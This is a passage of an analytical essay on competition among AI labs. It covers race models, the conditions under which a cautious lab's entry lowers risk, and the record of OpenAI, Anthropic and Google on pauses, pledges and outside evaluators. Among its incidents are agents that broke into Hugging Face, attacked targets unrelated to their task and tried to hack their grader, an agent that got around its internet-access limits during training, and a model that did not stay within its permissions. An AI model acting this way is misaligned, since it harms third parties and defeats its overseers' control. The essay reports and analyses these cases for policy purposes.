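The same calculation applies to a newcomer. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.8, the runner-up's is 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. A third team that enters below 0.6 changes nothing. If it enters at 0.7, the lead shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 80 per cent. If it enters at 0.9, it takes the lead, but again by only 0.1, so the chance of disaster is still 80 per cent, however good its founders' intentions. A newcomer makes the race safer only if its capability is above 1.0, because its lead is then longer than the original 0.2.

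Leaving changes the result too. If the leader of the original pair drops out, the other team has no rival and can take every precaution. But if there were also a third team at 0.55, the leader's departure would leave two teams only 0.05 apart, and the chance of disaster would rise to 90 per cent. In this model, then, one lab's absence usually makes a difference, and it can make things much better or much worse depending on which teams remain.

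### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also average over all the leads that chance might produce. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. A high *µ* means that skill decides the race and cutting corners gains little. With enmity at 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | *µ* = 1, two teams | *µ* = 1, five teams | *µ* = 4, two teams | *µ* = 4, five teams |
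|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 5% | 4% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

Adding teams never makes the race safer when all teams' capabilities are known or none are. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams add danger if skill matters little, but can make the race slightly safer if skill matters a lot, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

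Teams are safest when they know neither their own strength nor their rivals', but in the left half of the table, teams that know everyone's strength are safer than teams that know only their own. The claim in the paper's abstract that the more teams know, the greater the danger, is therefore too simple. Learning about rivals can make a race safer as well as more dangerous, because a team that finds it is far ahead can be careful with less risk of losing.

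In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real researchers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Today's labs publish their models' test scores and can try one another's products within hours of release, so they have presumably moved a long way towards the bottom row, except in what they know about one another's unreleased models.

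The model is very simple, with one prize, one moment of danger, and teams that can't talk to each other or change their capability. Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two profit-maximizing firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, and a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible once the better model gets ahead of safety research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a similar model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which the firms can race forever if the risk is low but will not if it is high. If the firms can hide their capabilities, it is harder for them to keep to a slower pace, because neither can be sure that the other is holding back.

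Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that with enough firms in the market, each will race even though AGI has a negative expected value for it. As an invented example, suppose that winning is worth 10 to a firm, a disaster is worth −100, and the risk of disaster is 15 per cent. Even if the firm were sure to win, its expected payoff would be 8.5 − 15, or −6.5. But if rivals would run the same risk without it, staying out has an expected payoff of −15, so it joins. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, suggests that this may be why some AI leaders warn publicly about the technology while pushing to build it. That would explain their behaviour without assuming that they are lying. This explanation assumes that staying out leaves the risk unchanged, but in the same model a race with fewer firms is safer.

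They also found that a firm can gain by binding itself to a slower and safer course. Rivals who believe the commitment have less reason to hurry, so they slow down too. A government project that put safety before speed could have a similar effect. So in the model, a careful entrant can make the race safer, but only if its caution is credible. A promise that the company can rewrite when it falls behind would not be.

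That worry is real if people in companies behave like the volunteers in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The experiment tested whether people would respond mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for it, or their position in the race. Its main finding was that falling behind led players to choose unsafe development. Executives have boards and lawyers, unlike players in a short game, but a careful lab in second place should expect the same temptation to develop unsafely.

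### When safety pays

In all these races, safety slows developers down and earns them nothing, so the race to the top that Anthropic hopes for cannot happen. That would require a safer product to be worth more to the company that makes it.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company provides a language model and several competing businesses pay to use it. The paper's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Such accidents damage an agency's reputation, and extra safety training makes them rarer, with diminishing returns. Under one possible setting of the model, four times as much training data halves the cost of accidents.

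Competition leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize their joint profits, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others. The company that supplies the model may invest too little in safety. It bears none of the cost of accidents directly, and the fees it negotiates give it only part of what its safety work is worth to everyone else. In the real market, the frontier labs are the suppliers. Minimum safety standards raise investment in the model, but strict ones cut profits and might drive the supplier out of the market.

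Tsoy also assumes that more safety training never makes the product less useful, whereas Armstrong and colleagues assume that every precaution slows a team down. Each assumption holds for some precautions. Teaching a chatbot not to insult customers improves the product, while delaying its release only loses sales. This is another reason to expect the race to the top to spread the practices that cost companies less.

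He excludes catastrophic risks from the model, and they would be hard to include. Customers can compare how often chatbots embarrass their owners, but there is no similar record of labs losing control of a superintelligence, so buyers would have to judge each lab's precautions themselves. The subtitle of *Trust AI Regulation?* calls discerning users "vital" to trust and effective regulation. Most customers lack the skill to judge precautions and have little reason to try, since a catastrophe would hit them just as hard if they had bought from another lab.

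Firms also have a commercial reason to deploy late. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci model firms that decide when to deploy AI whose safety is uncertain. The advantage of being first can push them to deploy too early, especially when their systems are so alike that they share the same flaws. But a firm that waits can learn from its rivals' experiments for free. A lab that cared mostly about safety could do this, studying what goes wrong with other labs' models before releasing its own.

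### The entry condition

A careful founder needs to know whether the world is safer with the new lab in it. If the risk of catastrophe from rivals alone is 15 per cent, joining helps if it lowers the total risk to 12 per cent, and does harm if it speeds up the race and raises the risk to 18 per cent. The new lab's own safety record is only one of the things that affect the total.

Suppose the new lab has a one-in-four chance of building AGI first, and would run a 3 per cent risk if it did. If its rivals' risk stays at 15 per cent, the total risk is a quarter of 3 plus three-quarters of 15, which is 12 per cent. If the new lab's entry makes its rivals hurry, and their risk rises to 23 per cent, the total is 18 per cent. Its entry lowers the total risk only if the rivals' risk stays below 19 per cent.

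So a lab five times as careful as its competitors does harm if it raises their risk by more than four percentage points. In a race to the top, the rivals copy the newcomer's methods. If that cuts their risk to 13 per cent, the total drops to 10.5 per cent, and most of the improvement still comes from the chance that the careful lab wins. If it has hardly any chance of winning, only its influence on the others matters. And if the same people could have brought the rivals down to 11 per cent by doing safety research without building, they should have done that, even though joining lowers the total from 15 per cent to 12.

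Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so founders have to guess them. They are most prone to wishful thinking when they guess how careful they will be compared with everyone else. But even if everyone guesses honestly, when ten groups consider starting a lab and each makes a different error, the ones that go ahead will tend to be the ones that were too optimistic. Bostrom and two colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence each had reasons to think their lab would be better than existing ones, and each added to the competition that the next founders gave as a reason to start.

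A lab has to keep passing the test after it enters, because its rivals respond later. A lab that fails shouldn't necessarily close. If its arrival has already raised the total risk from 15 per cent to 18, leaving may not bring the risk back to 15, since the other companies will keep the money, staff and habits they acquired while they were hurrying. Without the lab, the risk might now be 19 per cent. It can therefore be right for a lab to stay even if it should never have started, but its founders will find it very easy to believe they are in this situation.

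## What have the labs done when caution was costly?

The premise that care lowers the risk assumes that builders stay careful under pressure from rivals, investors or customers. Every major lab has now faced such pressure, and most have left written records of what they promised and what they did.

A precaution is costly if the company gives up something a rival can take, such as months of lead or a product that is ready to sell. Other precautions can still be worth having, but a careless company would adopt them too, for its reputation, so outsiders can learn little from them about which lab is careful. It also matters whether a company acted before anything went wrong, because the argument for having a careful company build superintelligence is largely about a system that developers might get only one chance to build safely.

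### OpenAI's promises

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI made perhaps the most demanding promise of any lab. It worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for adequate precautions, so it promised that if a project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

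OpenAI decides whether a rival has met this test, and it has never announced that one has. The case for applying the clause has grown, though. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it took too little care, and Anthropic now sells models that compete with OpenAI's best. OpenAI also hopes to have an AI system that can do deep-learning research by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. That is not the same as AGI, but on OpenAI's own forecast, a lab level with OpenAI would be close to the two-year window. OpenAI's June policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) describes five principles that guide its work, beginning with democratization.

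Altman and Brockman made another promise of this kind on 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They said they would rather never build it than lose control of it, and asked every frontier lab to commit to the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile but well-dated blog post, points out that they gave no numerical threshold, timetable or body to enforce the limit. Until someone supplies these, the promise doesn't require OpenAI to give anything up.

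OpenAI's promise of computing power was easier to check. In July 2023 it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team for aligning superintelligence. Sutskever and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, led the team and gave themselves four years. The pledge was smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI's computing power was growing fast. If the total had tripled every year (an invented rate), the pledged share would have been less than 1 per cent of it three years later. Even so, *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything near that share, and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for computing power.

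Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team after less than a year. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right and OpenAI had a lot more to do, while the company described the change as spreading the team's work across its research groups. Safety research competes with commercial work for processors, since one that is running alignment experiments can't also train the next model or serve paying customers.

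In April 2025 OpenAI loosened its Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities, by adding that it might adjust those requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

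The reasoning has some force, because refusing dangerous help on one chatbot protects few people if anyone can already get it from another. But if several labs adopt a clause like this, the least careful release lowers the standard for all of them, much as Alexander's Dr. Amoral set the pace for everybody else.

### The profit cap and the mission

OpenAI made its largest change because it needed money. When it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it promised Microsoft a share of future profits capped at 100 times Microsoft's investment, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, an article by a scholar of nonprofit accountability. Profits above the caps would go to the nonprofit. In late 2024 investors put in another $6.6 billion, which would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional company with no caps on investors' profits.

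OpenAI planned to end its nonprofit's control of the business, then reversed itself in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the deal it reached with them that October, the nonprofit, called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business and owns about a quarter of its shares. The business is now a public benefit corporation, which must consider interests beyond those of its shareholders, though its board decides how to weigh them.

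The cap worked much like Bostrom's windfall clause, which he thought firms could sign early at almost no cost. OpenAI's experience shows the weakness in this idea. Once investors could imagine reaching the cap, they made its removal a condition of their funding.

The Foundation isn't obviously poorer as a result. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion at the time of Musk's trial, which makes the Foundation's quarter worth more than $200 billion, and under the old arrangement the nonprofit would have been paid after the investors. It loses most from the change if OpenAI becomes extremely profitable, which is the case Bostrom wrote his clause for.

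In its 2023 tax filing, OpenAI described its aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its next filing gave the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, which is the wording of the 2018 Charter. The loss of "safely", the missing word in Mint's headline, matters less than the loss of the clause about financial return. The Charter discusses safety at length, and the loss of the financial clause reflects far better what happened to the company.

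It is doubtful that the Foundation would overrule the business. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' website marking the first year of the deal, found that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board. The second, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding such a director under the agreement with California.

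Musk had asked a court to rule on whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed its founding mission. He sought the removal of Altman and Brockman and more than $100 billion for the nonprofit. In May 2026 nine jurors unanimously found that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*. The jury took less than two hours. The time limits were three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, and Musk had argued that he did not understand how much OpenAI had changed until 2023. The Free Press Journal stressed that the jury had ruled on timing, not on whether OpenAI had acted lawfully. Musk said he would appeal.

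No court has decided whether OpenAI kept its mission, but a different case may come closer to deciding this. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who had negotiated the restructuring deal, alleged 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial.

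### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic was at first reluctant to push the frontier. Some people who had dealt with its founders understood this as a promise, though the company never published one. The reluctance came under strain almost at once. In April 2023, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had told investors the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. By March 2024, when it released Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic was plainly competing for the lead. It said the model outperformed rival models on most of the common tests.

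In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, does not include that unconditional pledge. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that it did not make sense to bind the company alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic promised regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals instead.

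There is a respectable argument for the change. Anthropic had hoped that governments and other companies would adopt similar limits, but few did. If it alone stopped development, less careful developers might overtake it, and preventing that was its stated reason for existing.

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leading team takes exactly as much care as its lead allows, whatever its ideals. A lab that will pause only when it is well ahead behaves like that team. Its policy may be sensible, but it no longer distinguishes a careful lab from an ordinary one. Rivals also learned that Anthropic would rewrite a commitment when competition made it hard to keep. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a commitment calms a race only if rivals believe it.

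Anthropic kept a finished model, Claude Mythos, from general release between February and June 2026, calling it too dangerous for the general public, and gave access to selected organisations. Amodei later estimated on X that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches records. An unauthorised group reached the model on the day Anthropic announced it. Still, this is the best evidence that Anthropic will give up an advantage for the sake of caution, because it lost time against its rivals and no disaster had forced it to act. Mowshowitz gives the company a mixed record overall, in which it sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and in some cases had little choice.

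### A delay before and after the stock market

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, in an $81 billion offering. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the passage, in which Amodei says the main purposes are to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so a thief who copied them would have the model. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks is a lot when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He added that Anthropic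 would wait longer if it needed to, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

People outside Anthropic may not be able to tell whether this was a real sacrifice. One commenter on LessWrong asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and was moving on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. That possibility has some support, since The Indian Express reported that three unreleased Anthropic models completed training between July and October. Another commenter thought that a fake pause would be so egregious that an employee would expose it. Tech Trenches complained more generally that nobody outside saw the original date or will see the new one.

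The best evidence of a change in behaviour is the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, in which it told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights. Tech Trenches, a critic of Anthropic, accepts that a false statement there would carry legal risk. The filing also shows that Anthropic made the decision before the flotation, and Anthropic warned in it that safety measures could slow its progress and reduce its revenue. The warning may make future delays easier, because shareholders who bought after reading it will find it harder to complain. They could still sell their shares, and the company's new owners have not yet had to choose between a long delay and a large profit. The shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of Amodei's essay, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors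 thought of the delay.

Amodei also announced that after training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, safety and security is exempt. He called the wait an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with less and less human involvement.

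If Anthropic had applied the rule after each of those three models, it would have kept its newest model out of capabilities research for about six weeks in four months. Its researchers would still have used the previous model, so the company would have lost only the difference between the two, which may be substantial. In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Self-reports like these are known to overstate gains. Since the company decides what counts as safety work and publishes no log, an outsider couldn't tell whether it had followed the rule.

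### Google's late reports

Google and its AI division, DeepMind, have made fewer dramatic promises. DeepMind's founders reportedly obtained an ethics board as part of the company's sale to Google in 2014, but Google never named the board's members. DeepMind then spent years seeking more legal independence from Google, without success. In 2018 Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated accepted norms, but it dropped the pledge in February 2025. Hassabis and a colleague explained the change by saying that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead in AI.

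Google had also joined other companies in promising governments that it would publish information about the capabilities and risks of major new models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, in late March 2025 and made it free to all users within days. It published the first safety document, a short model card, about three weeks later. Google said it had waited because the release was experimental, and that it would publish full documentation when the model became generally available. Sixty British parliamentarians later signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its promise.

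Google released the model three weeks before its model card, though writing a card costs very little compared with training a model. The delay was not a scandal, but "experimental" is a poor label for software that anyone can use for free, however reasonable it is for software that a few testers are trying.

### Did the pauses follow an accident?

The labs stopped or slowed work more often in 2026 than in all previous years, and most of these pauses followed an accident. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in one of its training runs got around the limits on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the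 run, then announced a much broader pause on training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume training when it was confident in additional safeguards.

Anthropic's summer pause also followed security incidents. In late July it disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during badly configured tests, some of them months earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the company then paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic said the pause covered external cyber evaluations and the riskier training environments.

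At the end of September, Reuters relayed a report in *The Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's testers had found, before any customer had the model, that it did not reliably stay within its permissions. Shelving it was the most impressive act of restraint in OpenAI's recent record, although it came after two accidents, when politicians and regulators were already watching.

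Stopping after an accident is normal engineering practice, as when airlines ground planes. It also fits Legg's and Sutskever's case for gradual development. If small failures with weaker systems teach developers how to make stronger ones safe, a lab that stops to learn from each failure is doing what it should. But OpenAI stopped, strengthened its controls, started again and had another escape within a month. Bostrom worried about a machine whose first serious failure leaves no chance to recover, and stopping afterwards offers no protection from that.

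An accident also gives companies self-interested reasons for caution. After July, a lab that carried on would have risked lawsuits, new laws and the loss of worried customers, so even a company indifferent to safety might have paused. Restraint before an accident is therefore better evidence that a company is careful. Anthropic's examples are Mythos and, by its own account, the pretraining delay. OpenAI's nearest example is the shelved model.

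### What outside evaluators may see

Because so much depends on the companies' own accounts, Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside them with "employee-like access". Several companies had already given METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access to their best internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but the companies approved what METR could disclose.

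Anthropic has come closer to keeping the promise. Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can object to in public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish information that would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the information and report their conclusions.

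So far, that access is only for METR. Anthropic is setting up three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need its approval to publish. Anthropic also chooses the evaluators. Before the announcement, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the report of a separate project, discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October, interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was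 probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a good reason, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same one. Readers therefore have to trust METR, which is better than having to trust Anthropic because METR criticizes the company freely. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic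 had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

Access has already turned up one discrepancy. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also read a confidential version, in which the company was less certain and thought it plausible that the pace had more than doubled. The difference matters because Anthropic's scaling policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed it. McCandlish promised an analysis of where Anthropic stands against the policy. The company's response will show whether the thresholds in version 3.0 have any force.

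OpenAI has kept less of its promise. Its post *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four AI research organisations as assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Each has a defined subject. Apollo, for instance, will spend four months investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot reviewing alignment tests.

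These are serious projects, but they operate under restrictions that few employees face. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seemed able to talk to staff at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee it hasn't approved in advance. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

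OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but thought the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI tied the programme to the voluntary accord it had signed at the White House and did not mention the pledge. The arrangement may turn out to be a first stage, but it is not yet "employee-like".

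### Grades and resignations

In the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and five other companies, including xAI and Meta, grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers how well it has prepared to control the superhuman systems it hopes to build. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so one might expect harsh grades, but harshness alone wouldn't explain why the labs whose founders talked most about danger generally did better than those that came to the subject later. The grades predate nearly all the pauses and version 3.0.

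Employees who resign have seen more of a lab's conduct than any outside grader. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped such terms once they became public, but the silence of people who left before then is weak evidence that they had no concerns. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on readiness for AGI, left in October 2024. He wanted more freedom to publish, and wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other lab, nor the world was ready for AGI.

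Researchers have also resigned from Anthropic. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on its safeguards, left in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organisation, how hard it is to let values govern actions. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit and warned that AI could kill all humans. He left before his shares had vested, NDTV reported, and about ten weeks before the company went public.

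It's hard to doubt the sincerity of someone who gives up shares just before a flotation, but he could still be wrong about the danger, and many colleagues who were just as worried stayed. The two people who resigned from Anthropic did not identify a particular rule that the company had broken. Leike and Kokotajlo complained about how OpenAI was behaving, which bears directly on whether a careful builder stays careful, while Coxon's warning bears more on whether anyone should be building at all.

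In the table below, a case counts as costly if the company lost time or sales in a way rivals could exploit, whatever its motive. The "cheap" cases include promises that may lead to such losses later.

| Kind | Case | What the company gave up | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly restraint | Anthropic withholds the first Claude, 2022 | About six months and an early place in the market | Fear of starting a race |
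| Costly restraint | Anthropic restricts Mythos, February to June 2026 | Part of its lead, by Amodei's estimate | Fear of misuse |
| Costly restraint | OpenAI pauses training, August and September 2026 | Weeks of work on its best models | Two accidents |
| Costly restraint | Anthropic pauses some training, summer 2026 | Several weeks | Accidents during tests |
| Costly restraint | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | An October launch | Failed internal tests, after the accidents |
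| Costly restraint, on Anthropic's word | Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | At least six weeks | Security and alignment, with no accident |
| Cheap restraint | Anthropic's 14-day waiting period | Two weeks of its newest model's help with capabilities research | Concern about recursive self-improvement |
| Cheap restraint | Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Some secrecy and staff time | Public promises after the Hugging Face attack |
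| Cheap restraint | OpenAI's 2018 clause on ceasing to compete, and its 2026 call for limits | Nothing until OpenAI decides that they apply | Fear of a late race, and of losing control |
| Abandoned commitment | OpenAI's computing power for alignment, 2023 to 2024 | The pledge of a fifth | Competing demands for computing power |
| Abandoned commitment | OpenAI's cap on investors' profits, 2019 to 2025 | The nonprofit's claim on everything above the cap | Investors' conditions |
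| Abandoned commitment | Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance, 2018 to 2025 | The pledge | Global competition |
| Abandoned commitment | Anthropic's unconditional pledge to pause, 2023 to 2026 | The pledge, except when it has a significant lead | Rivals who had made no such pledge |

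## Why do lab leaders who defended building now ask for a slower pace?

Anthropic gave up its unconditional pledge to pause in February 2026 because its rivals had not made one. Less than seven months later, Amodei asked for limits that would bind Anthropic and its rivals. He still wanted companies to build powerful AI, but he had changed his mind about how fast they should go and how much one careful company could achieve alone.

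### The pause they turned down

The labs had received a similar request in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by Musk, calling for a pause of at least six months. The signatories wanted the labs to use the time to agree on safety rules that outsiders could audit, and wanted governments to impose the pause if the labs refused. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei did not sign. Two months later all three signed the statement on extinction, which did not commit their companies to anything. For about three years, the labs publicly acknowledged the danger but declined to pause.

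In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei dropped that position but defended the original refusal. He wrote that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents, and they couldn't deceive, cheat or hack to any serious degree. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models provide a wealth of evidence about how AI goes wrong. He believes slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gave researchers even an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reach critical capabilities.

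This resembles Legg's "chicken and egg" argument of 2011, and it is a fair answer to anyone who wanted a six-month pause in 2023 for alignment experiments. But the letter's signatories mainly wanted rules, and writing rules or setting up an agency to enforce them doesn't require a dangerous model. In June 2026 Amodei himself worried that governments were at least a year behind the technology, and a delay in 2023 would have given them some of that time.

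The comparison with bacteria is also awkward for Anthropic, which was founded on the argument that safety researchers had to work on the largest models of the time. If researchers could learn so little about alignment from those models, Anthropic had less reason to be near the frontier so early. Amodei could reply that researchers needed to practise their methods, especially interpretability, before the dangerous models arrived.

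### From disclosure to a slower pace

Until 2026, the laws Anthropic supported mostly required companies to disclose information such as their safety procedures and any serious incidents. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained why he now wanted laws to go further. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew which dangers would appear first or how to test for them. He had also learned from Anthropic's own scaling policy that rigid requirements can make a company spend nearly all its effort on things that hardly matter while missing the biggest risks. Since then, he argued, Claude Mythos had shown beyond doubt that AI could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security.

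He therefore wanted the government to treat frontier models roughly as it treats aircraft. A qualified third party would test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

A lab whose models passed could still go as fast as it liked. In July, 1,171 employees of the labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division.

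The employees wanted a way to slow AI development, but weren't asking anyone to slow it yet, as Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He relayed a rough count that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's AI staff had signed. The signatories disagreed with one another. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, but he signed because he would rather have a plan than panic. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive. The letter is good evidence that many people who build these systems are worried, but not that they agree on what to do.

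By September, Amodei wanted to slow AI development. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He thought this progress could exceed people's ability to understand and control the results. A few weeks later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which supports his view that progress had sped up but doesn't show how close anyone is to losing control.

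His other reason was the July attack on Hugging Face. He described OpenAI's agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he worried that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned swarm with greater abilities could hijack computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave no calculation for the dates. The attack is hard to reconcile with his view in January that models absorb many humanlike characters and don't pursue one narrow goal, because these agents seem to have put their grade ahead of nearly everything else.

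Amodei presents his new position as an adjustment of the old one. Not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, he writes, and building it too fast is reckless, so Anthropic has always sought "a middle way". Until September, this meant spending heavily on safety while keeping up with the leaders. Now it includes limiting the speed of progress. He proposed three steps:

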